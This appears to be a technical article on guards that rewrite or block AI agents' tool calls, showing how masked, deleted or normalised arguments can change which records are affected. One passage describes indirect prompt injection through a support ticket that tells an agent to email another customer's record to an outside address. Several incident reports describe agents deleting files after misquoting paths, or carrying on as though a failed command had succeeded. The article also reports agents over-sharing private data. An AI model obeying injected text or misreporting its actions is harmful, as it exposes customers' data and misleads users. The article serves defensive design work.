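# Rewriting or blocking an AI agent's tool calls, and what each does to the action that runs

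## Tool calls and where they can be changed or stopped

An AI agent is a large language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as answer. The model only produces text. To look up a customer or send a message, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. Other software then executes the request. Tool calls can also move money, edit files or delete database rows, and nobody can predict exactly what a model will write, so many developers place a guard between the agent and its tools. A guard is software that inspects each call before it runs and can pass it, rewrite it, block it or refer it to a person.

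A blocked tool call leaves the database unchanged, but a rewritten (often called "sanitised") call still runs. Its effect depends on which argument the guard changed and how the service interprets the new value. The test of a guard is therefore the executed action, meaning the change or disclosure that results, because a clean-looking call is weak evidence of what happened.

### One call, from request to record

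Consider the customer-support agent of an online shop, which has four tools.

| Tool | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | `email` | returns the matching customer record, with its ID |
| `update_customer` | `customer_id`, `changes` | overwrites fields in that record |
| `delete_records` | `filter` | deletes every record that matches the filter |
| `send_email` | `to`, `subject`, `body` | sends a message to any address |

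A member of staff types that Dana Reyes, whose email address is dana.reyes@example.com, has moved to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds, and asks the agent to correct her record. The model first calls `find_customer` with the email address, and the service returns a record with the ID C-4417. Then the model writes a second call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_customer",
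    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": "C-4417",
      "changes": { "shipping_address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" }
    }
  }
}
```

The layout follows *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The example omits some metadata that the standard requires. Each tool comes with an input schema, a machine-readable list of its arguments and their types. A schema can require `customer_id` to be a string in a certain format, but it can't require that the string be Dana's ID.

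If the guard passes the call, the service turns it into a database query:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET shipping_address = '14 Mill Lane, Leeds'
WHERE customer_id = 'C-4417';
```

The database changes one row, and the service returns "1 record updated". That message is added to the text the model reads, and the model tells the staff member that the address is correct.

The `customer_id` argument is a selector, which picks the record. The new address is payload, the content that the call carries. In `send_email`, the `to` argument is a destination, which sets where the data goes. A mistake in the payload spoils one field of the right record, but if the selector is wrong, the call spoils a different record and leaves the right one unchanged.

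Only the model carried the ID from the first call to the second. The Model Context Protocol describes the same arrangement for shopping-basket IDs, which a server issues and the model must pass from call to call. It advises servers to treat such an ID as a name that confers no rights, and to check the caller's authorisation on every call. That check would stop a stranger from editing C-4417, but not a support agent that was entitled to edit every customer and had copied the wrong number.

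### Three places to intervene

A tool call can be changed or stopped at three points. The first is the text the model reads, which includes the user's request, incoming tickets and the results of previous calls. The second is the arguments the model writes, and the third is the query the database runs.

Filters on a model's prompts and replies are common. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, points out that these filters alone don't check the arguments a model chooses before the tool runs. The guide adds checks before the model reads a message, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its result. Only the second applies to the call itself. The guide's sample code examines only arguments that are plain strings, so it would not check the nested `changes` object in Dana's call.

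A tool call's arguments can be checked at several points. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends constraining the model's generation so that it can only produce arguments that fit the schema, validating them against the schema again just before the tool's code runs, and enforcing business rules such as payment limits at a gateway in front of the service. It also warns developers against checking only what users type, because a model can produce a bad argument through ordinary reasoning, without an attacker.

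A guard at the third place can read parts of the query that are hidden at the earlier places. For Dana's update, the service builds the `WHERE` clause from its own template, so a guard in front of the service never sees it. Some tools expose the whole query earlier. One example in the Model Context Protocol is a tool named `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is the database query itself. The shop's `delete_records` exposes only part of the query, in its filter. A guard close to the database can also count the rows that a filter matches before the deletion runs. But it usually has no record of what the user asked for by then, which makes it hard to judge whether 3,000 rows is too many.

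### Four responses

Suppose the agent calls `delete_records` with the filter `last_order < '2019-01-01'`. The guard can let the call run unchanged, which deletes every record whose last order was before 2019. It can rewrite the call, perhaps by adding `AND status = 'closed'`, so that it deletes fewer records. It can block the call, so that nothing runs and the agent receives an error. Or it can hold the call for a person to review.

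The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that client software show the user the arguments before sending them. People who are asked about every call soon approve them without reading, so a guard needs a rule for when to ask. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small model to choose between executing, asking and refusing. The model asks only when a call may be reasonable but has a specific gap: a missing safety-critical value, authority that someone has only relayed, an irreversible high-impact effect, or a bulk action on a protected set of records. The deletion above meets at least one of these criteria. The model's instructions also forbid it to change the tool name or the arguments, so it never rewrites a call.

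Some designs fall between rewriting and blocking. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required ID is missing, and let the agent try again up to a set limit. After that, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks an unsafe call and returns advice, which may name a call that must come first or supply repaired arguments. In both cases the agent, not the guard, writes the call that finally runs. Unlike silent rewriting, this lets the model, which has access to the user's request, reject a repair that doesn't serve it, and lets the guard check the new call like any other.

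### Two purposes, and one kind of attack

People build guards for two purposes. One is to keep data from tools that do not need it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three production models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that 81 to 88% of tool calls under default prompts included privacy-sensitive data the tool did not require. With explicit privacy instructions, 36 to 76% still did. This oversharing occurred without an attacker. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

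The other purpose is to prevent a harmful act, such as a mass deletion or a payment to a fraudster. Such a call may contain no personal data. The two purposes need different remedies. If a legitimate call discloses too much, the guard should let it run with less data, but a rewritten version of a harmful call may be just as harmful. A guard that serves one purpose well can fail at the other. Masking every email address protects privacy but also disables `find_customer`, which can search only by email address.

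Indirect prompt injection can cause an honest user's agent to make harmful calls. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text. An attacker who can add to that text through an email, a web page or a support ticket can insert instructions, and the model may follow them as though they came from the user. A ticket to the shop might include a line telling the agent to look up another customer and send the record to an outside address. The agent would then call `find_customer` and `send_email`, both of which it uses routinely. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the danger as a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls.

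The call alone may not reveal the attack. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested this with 123 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks. Each task yielded a pair with identical action and instruction text, differing only in whether the instruction came from the trusted user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that looks only at the action can do no better than chance on such pairs. When shown the source, a 3-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised member as riskier in 56% of pairs (counting ties as half), and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%. The test shows that a guard needs information about where an instruction came from as well as what the call contains, although a working agent often cannot label the source as cleanly as the test does.

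### The theory of run-time enforcement

Well before language models had tools, Schneider analysed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it when it is about to violate a policy. Later writers call this truncation. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far and the one about to happen, not the program's later steps or the other courses it might have taken.

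Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one. For the shop, a similar rule would forbid `send_email` to an outside address after any `find_customer` call.

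Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, policies under which some "bad thing" must never happen. If Γ is the set of acceptable executions, σ is an execution and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then Γ is a safety property when

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ : σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every violation has a definite moment after which no continuation τ can repair it. "Never email a customer record to a stranger" meets this condition. "Every customer who pays eventually receives the goods" does not, because at any moment the goods may still be on their way. Information flow also fails the condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output had the secret been different, and one execution cannot show that. A monitor can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the file-reading rule, and it then stops harmless messages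 too.

The theory also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is hard to meet. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and a rule about sending has to cover them all. An agent with a general-purpose command line, for example, can send mail without calling `send_email`.

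Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, extended the theory to monitors that can suppress an action, insert one, or do both. Rewriting a tool call fits this model because the guard suppresses the original call and inserts another. Blocking a single call fits too, since the agent carries on afterwards, whereas Schneider's monitor would have ended the session. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed agents after a guard named AttriGuard had intervened. The agent went on to reach the authorised outcome in 12 of 13 runs where the guard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of nine runs where it blocked an authorised one. The counts are small and concern one implementation, but they show that a block doesn't necessarily determine how the run ends.

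Much of the extra power of edit automata comes from their ability to delay actions. For example, to enforce the policy that every payment must eventually have a confirmation, an edit automaton can withhold the payment, wait for the confirmation and release both. Ray shows that a guard that must decide before each irreversible call cannot enforce this policy without sometimes blocking a payment that the agent was about to confirm. Letting such a guard substitute one call for another does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce. The original model of edit automata also leaves out the results of actions, and an agent usually waits for a result before it writes its next call. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) introduced monitors that transform both actions and results. This matters for tool calls because a guard that suppresses a deletion has to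 return some result to the agent, and a false report of success would mislead the agent at every later step.

The theory sets two requirements for a monitor. Soundness means that whatever runs obeys the policy. Transparency means that behaviour which already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. Either is trivial to meet alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is transparent. Ray applies a strict version of transparency to tool calls, under which a guard may not block or alter any call in a compliant sequence. The looser version of 2005 permits a change that leaves an equivalent action. Lower-casing Dana's email address before the lookup breaks the strict rule but satisfies the looser one if the shop's database ignores case. Whether two calls are equivalent therefore depends on the service, and a guard cannot determine it from the text of the call.

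Blocking can never break a safety policy in this model, because doing nothing adds no bad step, but a substitute call can. Ray therefore requires that the substitute itself be acceptable given everything that has already run, so a guard that rewrites calls must check its own output. Even then, the guard ensures only what the policy states. For example, a guard that strips every email address from outgoing arguments fully enforces "no email address leaves the company", regardless of what else the altered calls do.

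The main weakness of rewriting tool calls is that mistakes are hard to notice. If a guard wrongly rewrites a legitimate call, the service executes the new call and reports success, even though the call may have changed another customer's record or deleted more records than the user meant. Wrongly blocking the call would stall the task, but the agent would receive an error that someone could trace.

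## How a changed argument changes the action

Arguments play different roles in a call, and a change that is harmless in one role can be destructive in another.

### Roles

Dana's update involved a selector (her customer ID) and a payload (her new address), and `send_email` has a destination. The other two roles are option and credential. An option, such as `limit: 50`, adjusts how a tool works. Setting `dry_run: true` makes the tool report what it would do without doing it. A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves that the caller is allowed to act.

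The same kind of data can have different roles in different arguments. Dana's email address is a selector in `find_customer`, a destination in `send_email`, and payload in `update_customer` when a member of staff asks the agent to record a new address. A guard that masks every email address therefore causes three different failures. The search finds nobody, the message has no valid recipient, and the update succeeds but stores the mask in Dana's record instead of her address.

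Some arguments have two roles. The path given to a file-saving tool sets where the file is saved, and if a file already exists at that path, it also determines which file is overwritten.

### Changes and outcomes

Guards commonly change a value in one of five ways. Deletion removes the argument. Masking replaces the value with a label such as `[EMAIL]` or a row of asterisks. Truncation keeps only part of the value, such as the last four digits. Normalisation converts it to a standard form, for example by lower-casing it or trimming spaces. Substitution replaces it with a valid but false value, such as an invented name or another customer's number.

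In the table, "same action" means the same operation on the same target, even if the content has suffered.

| Role | Deletion | Masking | Truncation | Normalisation | Valid but false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Error if the schema requires it; otherwise wider or wrong target | Nothing found; different operation if the tool creates missing records | Nothing found, wrong target or wider target | Same action; sometimes nothing found or wrong target | Wrong target |
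| Destination | Error; wrong target if the tool has a default | Error; different operation for some file paths | Error or wrong target | Same action; sometimes wrong target or different operation | Wrong target |
| Payload | Error, or same action with content missing | Same action, with the mask as content | Same action, with content cut short | Same action | Same action, with false content |
| Option | Tool's default applies: same action, wider target or different operation | Error; different operation if the tool accepts any text | Error or changed scope | Usually same action | Wider target or different operation |
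| Credential | Error; wrong target if the tool falls back on another account | Error | Error | Same action or error | Error; wrong target if it opens another account |

Changing a call's options causes trouble mostly when the guard removes one and the tool falls back on its default. If a guard strips `dry_run: true` and the tool's default is `false`, a test run becomes a real deletion. Masking can reverse a yes-or-no option, because many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true. If the guard replaces `notify_customer: false` with `[REDACTED]`, a tool that doesn't check types may send the notification.

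A search that finds nothing leaves the database unchanged, but the agent still acts on the result. It might tell a colleague that Dana isn't a customer, or create a second record for her. When a filter excludes a record, masking can instead make the action affect more records than intended. If the agent tries to delete everyone except Dana and her email address is masked, the call deletes Dana too, because no record has the address `[EMAIL]`.

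### Wider target: the missing filter

Deleting a selector can turn an operation on one record into an operation on all of them. Prisma's *Null and undefined* documents how this happens in Prisma, a library that lets JavaScript and TypeScript programs query a database without writing SQL. In JavaScript, `null` is a value meaning "empty", whereas `undefined` means that nobody supplied a value. A `null` condition in a Prisma filter matches the records whose field is empty, but Prisma leaves an `undefined` condition out of the query.

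Suppose the shop adds a tool that deletes the staff notes on one customer. A customer can have many notes, so the developer uses `deleteMany`:

```typescript
prisma.note.deleteMany({ where: { customerId: args.customer_id } })
```

The model calls a tool to delete one customer's notes, with `customer_id` set to C-4417. A privacy guard classifies the ID as personal data and removes `customer_id` from the call. When the tool's code reads `args.customer_id`, JavaScript returns `undefined`. Prisma then leaves the customer condition out of the query, and the database deletes the notes on every customer. Prisma's documentation describes the same result for user records, where `deleteMany` with an `undefined` ID deletes all of them. A schema that required `customer_id` would prevent this only if the software validated the call after the guard had changed it.

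The effect of a missing value also depends on the operator around it. Prisma returns no records if the only condition inside an `OR` is `undefined`, but returns all records if the same happens inside an `AND` or a `NOT`. A guard that checks only the value it is removing therefore can't determine whether the query will return everything or nothing.

Converting `null` to `undefined` is useful in an update's payload, where an `undefined` field stays as it was and a `null` erases the stored value. Prisma therefore advises developers to make this conversion when a user leaves an optional field blank. If a developer put the conversion in a shared helper function and applied it to filters too, it would remove any filter whose value was `null`.

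Prisma's `strictUndefinedChecks` raises an error when a program explicitly passes `undefined`. To omit a field, the developer must then write `Prisma.skip`. In version 7 the check is a preview feature that developers must enable, and it does not catch a guard that empties the whole `where` object, because an empty filter contains no `undefined` value. One developer, in *have you ever accidentally delete all the table data with prisma*, describes a team that lost a table's data and then used a layer that every query passes through to check that each `updateMany` and `deleteMany` has a condition. Such a check has to examine values as well as keys, because `{ id: undefined }` contains a key but sets no condition.

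### Wider target: the empty path

The 2015 fault in Steam, Valve's games platform, had the same form in a different language. Steam's start-up script for Linux contained this line:

```bash
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The command `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` deletes everything in Steam's data folder without asking. `$STEAMROOT` stands for the folder's path, and the asterisk means everything in it. If the variable is empty, the shell, which interprets the command, runs `rm -rf "/"*` and deletes everything from the top of the file system down. According to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug*, Valve meant the line to reset Steam, but it also ran when the data folder was missing. File permissions protected the operating system but not the user's own files on any connected drive. The user who reported the bug had moved his Steam folder, and he lost files on a 3-terabyte external drive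 as well, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. bit-tech quotes him as saying that he kept his backups there.

The script did damage because its fixed text included a slash. The variable was supposed to supply the rest of the path, but it was empty, which left only the slash, a valid path and the broadest one possible. Any tool that builds a path, web address or filter by joining an argument to fixed text has the same weakness. For example, if the ID is missing, a tool that deletes `/customers/{id}` may send a deletion request for `/customers/`.

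In Steam's line, masking the path would have been safer than removing it. No folder named `[PATH]` exists, so `rm -rf "[PATH]/"*` finds nothing to delete and, because of the `-f` option, reports no error. A mask made of asterisks can be dangerous, though. If an agent runs `rm 4417-reyes.csv` and a guard covers the name with asterisks, the command becomes `rm **********.csv`. The shell treats asterisks as wildcards, so the command deletes every CSV file in the folder.

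Agents have caused similar losses with no guard involved, when software garbled a path before a command used it. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* is a user's report from June 2026 about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. After moving a folder to another drive as asked, the agent tried to delete the empty original. It put the path in quotation marks inside a command that was already quoted. By the user's account, Windows stripped the quotes in a way that left only the root of the drive, `C:\`, as the target. The user lost about 200 gigabytes and had to reinstall Windows.

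The user made this diagnosis with the help of a language model, but a member of Cursor's support staff replied that it matched a known problem with nested quotes on Windows. Another user described the same fault on a `D:` drive in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. Adding or removing quotation marks rewrites a command, and guards often do this to make the command safe.

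### Wrong target: two names for one account

Normalisation can change what a value refers to, even though it is supposed to preserve it. Spotify's 2013 post *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking* describes an attack from some years earlier in which this happened. The service accepted usernames in almost any script, so it converted each name to a canonical form to recognise variants as the same name. For instance, "BigBird" and "bigbird" both became "bigbird".

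The attack used a name written in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. The conversion function turned it into "BIGBIRD" when applied once and into "bigbird" when applied a second time. To take over the account "bigbird" (Spotify's invented example), an attacker did the following:

1. The attacker registered ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. Spotify applied the function once and got "BIGBIRD". No account had that canonical name, so registration succeeded.
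2. The attacker requested a password reset for the new account. Spotify again applied the function once to the original name, and sent the reset link to the attacker's own email address.
3. The attacker opened the link and chose a password. At this step Spotify applied the function to "BIGBIRD", got "bigbird", and set the new password on the victim's account.

Each step followed the rules, and the attacker never needed access to the victim's email. The forum manager challenged the user who had reported the problem to take over his account, and within minutes the account had a new password.

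Spotify's engineers had assumed that the function was idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Lower-casing ordinary English letters is idempotent, but the function they used was idempotent only for characters in version 3.2 of the Unicode character standard, and the raised capitals were newer. An earlier version of Python had raised an error for characters outside that version, but an upgrade removed the error and nobody noticed. Spotify fixed this by applying the function twice and rejecting any name for which the two results differed.

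A guard that normalises arguments adds another application of some function in front of a service that may have its own. Idempotence alone is not enough here, because the two functions may differ. If g is the guard's normaliser and s is the service's, the guard preserves the target only when

s(g(x)) = s(x)

for every value x that can occur. Suppose g lower-cases everything. If s does too, the condition holds. If the service compares IDs exactly, then s changes nothing, and `c-4417` no longer matches `C-4417`, so the search fails. On a Linux server, where `Report.txt` and `report.txt` can be two different files, the lower-cased call may open the wrong one. A guard that checks a value before normalising it has a further problem, since it has approved something other than what runs.

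Deleting an argument can also lead to the wrong target. Prisma's `findFirst` function returns the first record that meets a condition, or the first record in the table if the condition is `undefined`. If the shop built `find_customer` on this function and a guard removed Dana's email address, the tool would return a stranger's record with a genuine ID. The agent would then pass that ID to `update_customer`, which would write Dana's address to the stranger's record. A guard that inspected only the second call would find nothing wrong, because that call would be well formed.

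Valid but false values make this outcome almost certain. Some privacy tools replace a real value with a realistic one so that the text still reads naturally. This works in a document, but a false customer number in a selector may belong to somebody, and a false email address in a destination may reach a real inbox. If a guard has to invent an email address, one ending in `.invalid` is safer, because no real domain can have that ending. Truncating a destination carries a similar risk. Cutting the last letter from an address ending in `.com` leaves `.co`, Colombia's domain, and the message may be delivered there.

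### How many records a shortened number matches

Companies often show only the last four digits of a card or order number. A person who already knows the full number can recognise it from the ending, but a database has to search for it. If N identifiers are spread evenly and k digits survive, the number that match is about

N / 10ᵏ

With a million orders and four digits, this is 1,000,000 / 10,000, or 100 candidates.

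Suppose orders are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and a guard cuts order number 824,417 to its last four digits, 4417. One hundred orders share that ending. A tool that searches by ending and picks a match at random has a 1% chance of choosing the right order. One that cancels every match cancels 99 wrong orders along with the right one. A tool that looks up the exact number finds order 4,417, which is real and probably belongs to somebody else. This error is the hardest to notice because the tool finds exactly one match and has no ambiguity to report.

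The formula holds only if the surviving digits are evenly spread. This is usually true of the last digits of numbers issued in sequence, but not of the first. If the million orders run from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, every one starts with 1, so the first four digits take only 1,000 different values, and each value matches 1,000 orders.

Small databases are less safe than the formula may suggest. With 1,000 customers whose numbers are assigned at random, the average customer shares a four-digit ending with 0.1 others. The chance that at least one other customer has the same ending is about 1 − e^(−N/10ᵏ), or 9.5%. So roughly 95 of the 1,000 customers have an ambiguous number, and a developer who tests the guard on two or three records will probably see no problem. The expected number of colliding pairs is about N² / (2 × 10ᵏ), which is 50 here. For a million random numbers, reducing the expected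 number of pairs to 0.5 requires 12 surviving digits, at which point the guard hides very little.

### Different operation: a move that becomes a rename

Some commands do one thing if their target exists and another if it doesn't. This is the suspected reason that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost a user's files in July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) relays the account of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who asked the agent to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and tried to move the files there. By Gupta's analysis, Windows renamed each file to the intended folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before and only the last survived.

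The renaming is normal behaviour. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the Windows command, the same syntax moves a file into the target if the target is an existing folder and otherwise renames the file. The overwriting is less certain. Microsoft documents that `move` asks before it overwrites a file, unless the command runs from a batch script. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, one commenter objected that a wildcard move of several files to a missing folder stops with an error, and another that Windows creates the folder. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had prepared the analysis with AI help. He reported that the files were gone, but nobody in that discussion established exactly how.

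A guard that masks folder names can cause an agent to overwrite files. Suppose an agent moves two invoices to two different folders, and the guard replaces both folder names with `[PATH]`. No folder has that name, so the first move renames the first invoice to `[PATH]`. The second move gives the second invoice the same name, and on Linux the `mv` command overwrites the first invoice by default without prompting. This happens because a fixed mask replaces every value it covers with the same text, so the two destinations become one.

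Even normalising a path can change what a call does. A commenter in the same discussion showed that when the target of a move ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder and reports an error if that folder doesn't exist. Many path-cleaning functions remove the final backslash as redundant. A guard that uses one would turn a call that fails safely into one that renames a file. On Linux, `mv -t` is more reliable because it always treats its target as a folder and never renames.

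### Different operation: an update that creates a record

Databases have a combined operation, often called an upsert, that updates a record if it exists and inserts a new one if it doesn't. Developers like it because it saves a search. Suppose the shop replaces `update_customer` with a tool named `save_customer`, which identifies people by email address, and that the agent uses it to correct Dana's address. A guard masks the email address before the call runs, and the service builds this query:

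```sql
INSERT INTO customers (email, shipping_address)
VALUES ('[EMAIL]', '14 Mill Lane, Leeds')
ON CONFLICT (email) DO UPDATE
SET shipping_address = EXCLUDED.shipping_address;
```

The first line inserts a new record, but the `ON CONFLICT` clause switches to an update if another record already has the same email address. No customer has the email address `[EMAIL]`, so the database creates a record with Dana's new street address and no name. The tool returns "1 record saved". Dana's real record still has her old street address, so her next parcel goes there.

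An hour later, a colleague asks the agent to correct another customer's address, and the guard applies the same mask. This time the record exists, so the database overwrites Dana's street address in it with the second customer's, and the tool again returns "1 record saved". The masking changed the operation in the first call and led to the wrong target in the second. With a plain update, the database would have matched no rows either time, and the tool could have reported that.

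### Different operation: a placeholder that the shell obeys

A placeholder is a label that stands in for a real value, and software may later replace it with the original. Many placeholders are written in angle brackets, but in a shell command `<` takes a program's input from a file and `>` sends its output to one.

Suppose the support agent can also run commands, and looks for Dana's orders with a search tool called `grep`:

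```bash
grep dana.reyes@example.com orders.csv
```

The guard replaces the email address with `<customer>`:

```bash
grep <customer> orders.csv
```

The shell reads this as a command to run `grep` with input from a file named `customer` and output to `orders.csv`. It opens the files from left to right. If nothing named `customer` exists in the folder, the shell reports an error and stops, leaving `orders.csv` unchanged. If something with that name does exist, the shell then opens `orders.csv` for writing, which empties it. `grep` then starts without a search term, so it prints a usage message and exits. The agent receives only that message, which doesn't mention that `orders.csv` was emptied.

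Putting the placeholder in single quotes prevents this, because the shell then passes it to `grep` as ordinary text, and the search finds nothing. Passing the program its arguments as a list, without a shell, has the same effect. Unquoted square brackets are no safer, because the shell reads `[EMAIL]` as a pattern that matches any file whose name is one of those five letters. Whether a mask is harmless depends on the program that interprets it.

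### Errors and silent failures

Most of these failures produced no useful error. Spotify accepted the attacker's new password as valid, and its staff learned of the problem from a forum post. In the first Cursor case, the command printed a long list of files that Windows had refused to delete, but the agent had described the command as removing an empty folder. Cursor's record of deleted files included none of the lost files, because it covered only deletions made through a separate file-deletion tool. Asking a person to approve the command might not have helped, since a Cursor support employee conceded, in reply to the second report, that the collapse of the path "isn't visible at a glance".

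The better repairs turn a silent wrong action into an error. Prisma's strict check rejects the `undefined` value, and Spotify's wrapper rejects the unstable username. Similarly, a guard that can't let a selector or destination through intact should stop the call instead of sending whatever remains.

Rewriting the payload is usually less risky than rewriting a selector or destination. A masked word in an email or a shortened note damages one message or one field, and the right person or record still receives it. Amounts are an exception, since a payment of 1,500 cut to 150 is a serious mistake even when it reaches the right account. We can't tell from these incidents how often each failure occurs, but they support the working rule that most of the risk of a silent wrong action comes from changes to selectors and destinations.

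## Cutting arguments down to what the tool needs

ToolMinimize, a system built by Li and Xu, works out which data a tool needs, then removes or coarsens the rest. By contrast, a guard that masks every email address treats all tools alike. ToolMinimize sits between the agent and the tool and requires no changes to either. Li and Xu designed it mainly to protect data from companies that run tools honestly but keep, analyse or sell what they receive. It isn't meant to stop prompt injection.

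In the paper's main example, a user asks about next Thursday's weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full street address. The service needs only a city and a date, but its operator can infer from the hospital's name that the user may have cancer.

### Classify, score, analyse, rewrite

ToolMinimize processes each call in four stages. The first finds sensitive items and sorts them into ten categories, each with a sensitivity score from 1 to 4. Direct identifiers, health details and financial details score 4. Locations, family ties and partial identifiers such as age score 3. Habits, schedules and intentions score 2, and hints from context score 1. More than 40 text patterns match items such as phone numbers, and other rules match words that only imply something sensitive, such as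 "bankruptcy attorney" or the name of a hospital. Ordinary personal-data filters tend to miss a hospital's name because it doesn't identify a person.

The second stage scores how much the call over-shares, using a formula explained below. ToolMinimize logs this score even when rewriting is off, so a team can measure its agent's over-sharing before turning rewriting on.

The third stage determines what the tool needs. ToolMinimize removes any optional argument that contains sensitive data. It handles required arguments with rules for common types of tool. It reduces weather locations to cities, makes calendar titles generic, and removes identifiers from search queries and facility names from map queries. It sends email fields to review. A single generic rule covers all other tools, which account for 62.2% of the scenarios in Li and Xu's benchmark.

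The last stage removes, substitutes, truncates or generalises values in the arguments. Truncation here includes rounding map coordinates and cutting a nine-digit US postcode to five digits. Generalisation makes a value less precise, for example by replacing a street address with "New York, NY".

The rule for optional arguments is unsafe for tools that change records. "Optional" in a schema means only that the call is valid without the argument. If the shop's note-deletion tool listed `customer_id` as optional, this rule could strip the ID and delete every customer's notes. A developer who adopts the method should never let it remove arguments that select which records to act on, even if the schema marks them as optional.

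### The privacy cost of a call

The formula for a call to tool t with arguments a is

PC(t, a) = Σⱼ S(pⱼ) · E(f) · N(pⱼ, f)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the sensitive items in the call, and f is the server that runs the tool. S is the item's sensitivity. E is exposure, which depends on who runs the server. It is 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company under contract, and 1 for an outside company with no contract. N is necessity, which is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't.

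The weather service in the example is an outside company with no contract, and it needs only a city.

| Item sent | S | E | N | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital name | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Street address | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Original call** | | | | **10** |
| "New York, NY" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rewritten call** | | | | **0** |

If the weather software ran on the user's device, the original call would score 2.

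Because N multiplies every other term in the score, an argument that counts as necessary adds nothing to the score, however sensitive its data is. Eighteen of the 73 tool calls in the main benchmark, all of them emails or messages, scored 0 before any rewriting, although some of the texts mentioned matters the task didn't call for, such as a lost job. Li and Xu therefore added an optional step in which a language model judges whether the task needs each item. This step takes about 0.8 seconds per call, while the rules alone take under 2 milliseconds. If another company hosts the model, the step also discloses the data to that company.

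The score works better for comparing guards than for judging a single call. Li and Xu varied the weights in 110 ways, and the ranking of the methods they compared never changed. But when three language models rated the severity of each call, their ratings had almost no correlation with the score (0.04, even after a model had judged necessity item by item). Li and Xu attribute this to the ratings being nearly all high. The formula also adds items separately, although a name and a diagnosis together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. And a call stripped of all its data gets a perfect score of 0, so the score doesn't measure whether the tool can still do its job.

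### How often agents send too much

Li and Xu tested 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off, and found that most calls over-shared. They gave each request to the three models with and without privacy instructions, for a total of 120 queries. They wrote the requests to contain personal information, so the rate applies to tasks of that kind, not to all of an agent's traffic.

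Newer models do much the same. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. Without protection, the models released about 80% of the values they should have withheld or checked with the user first. They also completed 96% of the tasks, so a developer who tested only for task completion would have missed the problem.

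Agents often disclose private facts through free-text arguments such as `notes`, because a schema can't specify what belongs in them. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran nine agents through business workflows and compared what each tool received with a list of what it was allowed to receive. In cases where the list forbade disclosing private facts, the agents disclosed them 51% of the time in support tickets and 35% of the time in notes handing work to another team.

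Instructing the model is a poor substitute for a guard. With a privacy instruction, the four newer models released at most 8% of the values they should have withheld, but their task success fell to 48–87%, depending on the model and task type.

### Lower cost, valid arguments and failed maps

Li and Xu tested ToolMinimize on live output by running 90 scenarios through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which produced 307 tool calls. Rewriting the calls lowered the privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude.

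These percentages count only the items the classifier detected. Its text patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers, and adding a language-processing library that recognises names raised this to 73.9%. An undetected identifier adds nothing to the score and reaches the tool unchanged, so the true reduction in disclosure is smaller than reported.

Li and Xu also report 100% task completion, meaning that the rewritten arguments fitted the schema and kept everything marked as necessary. ToolMinimize uses the same schema and markings to decide what to remove, so the result mostly confirms that the software applied its rules correctly.

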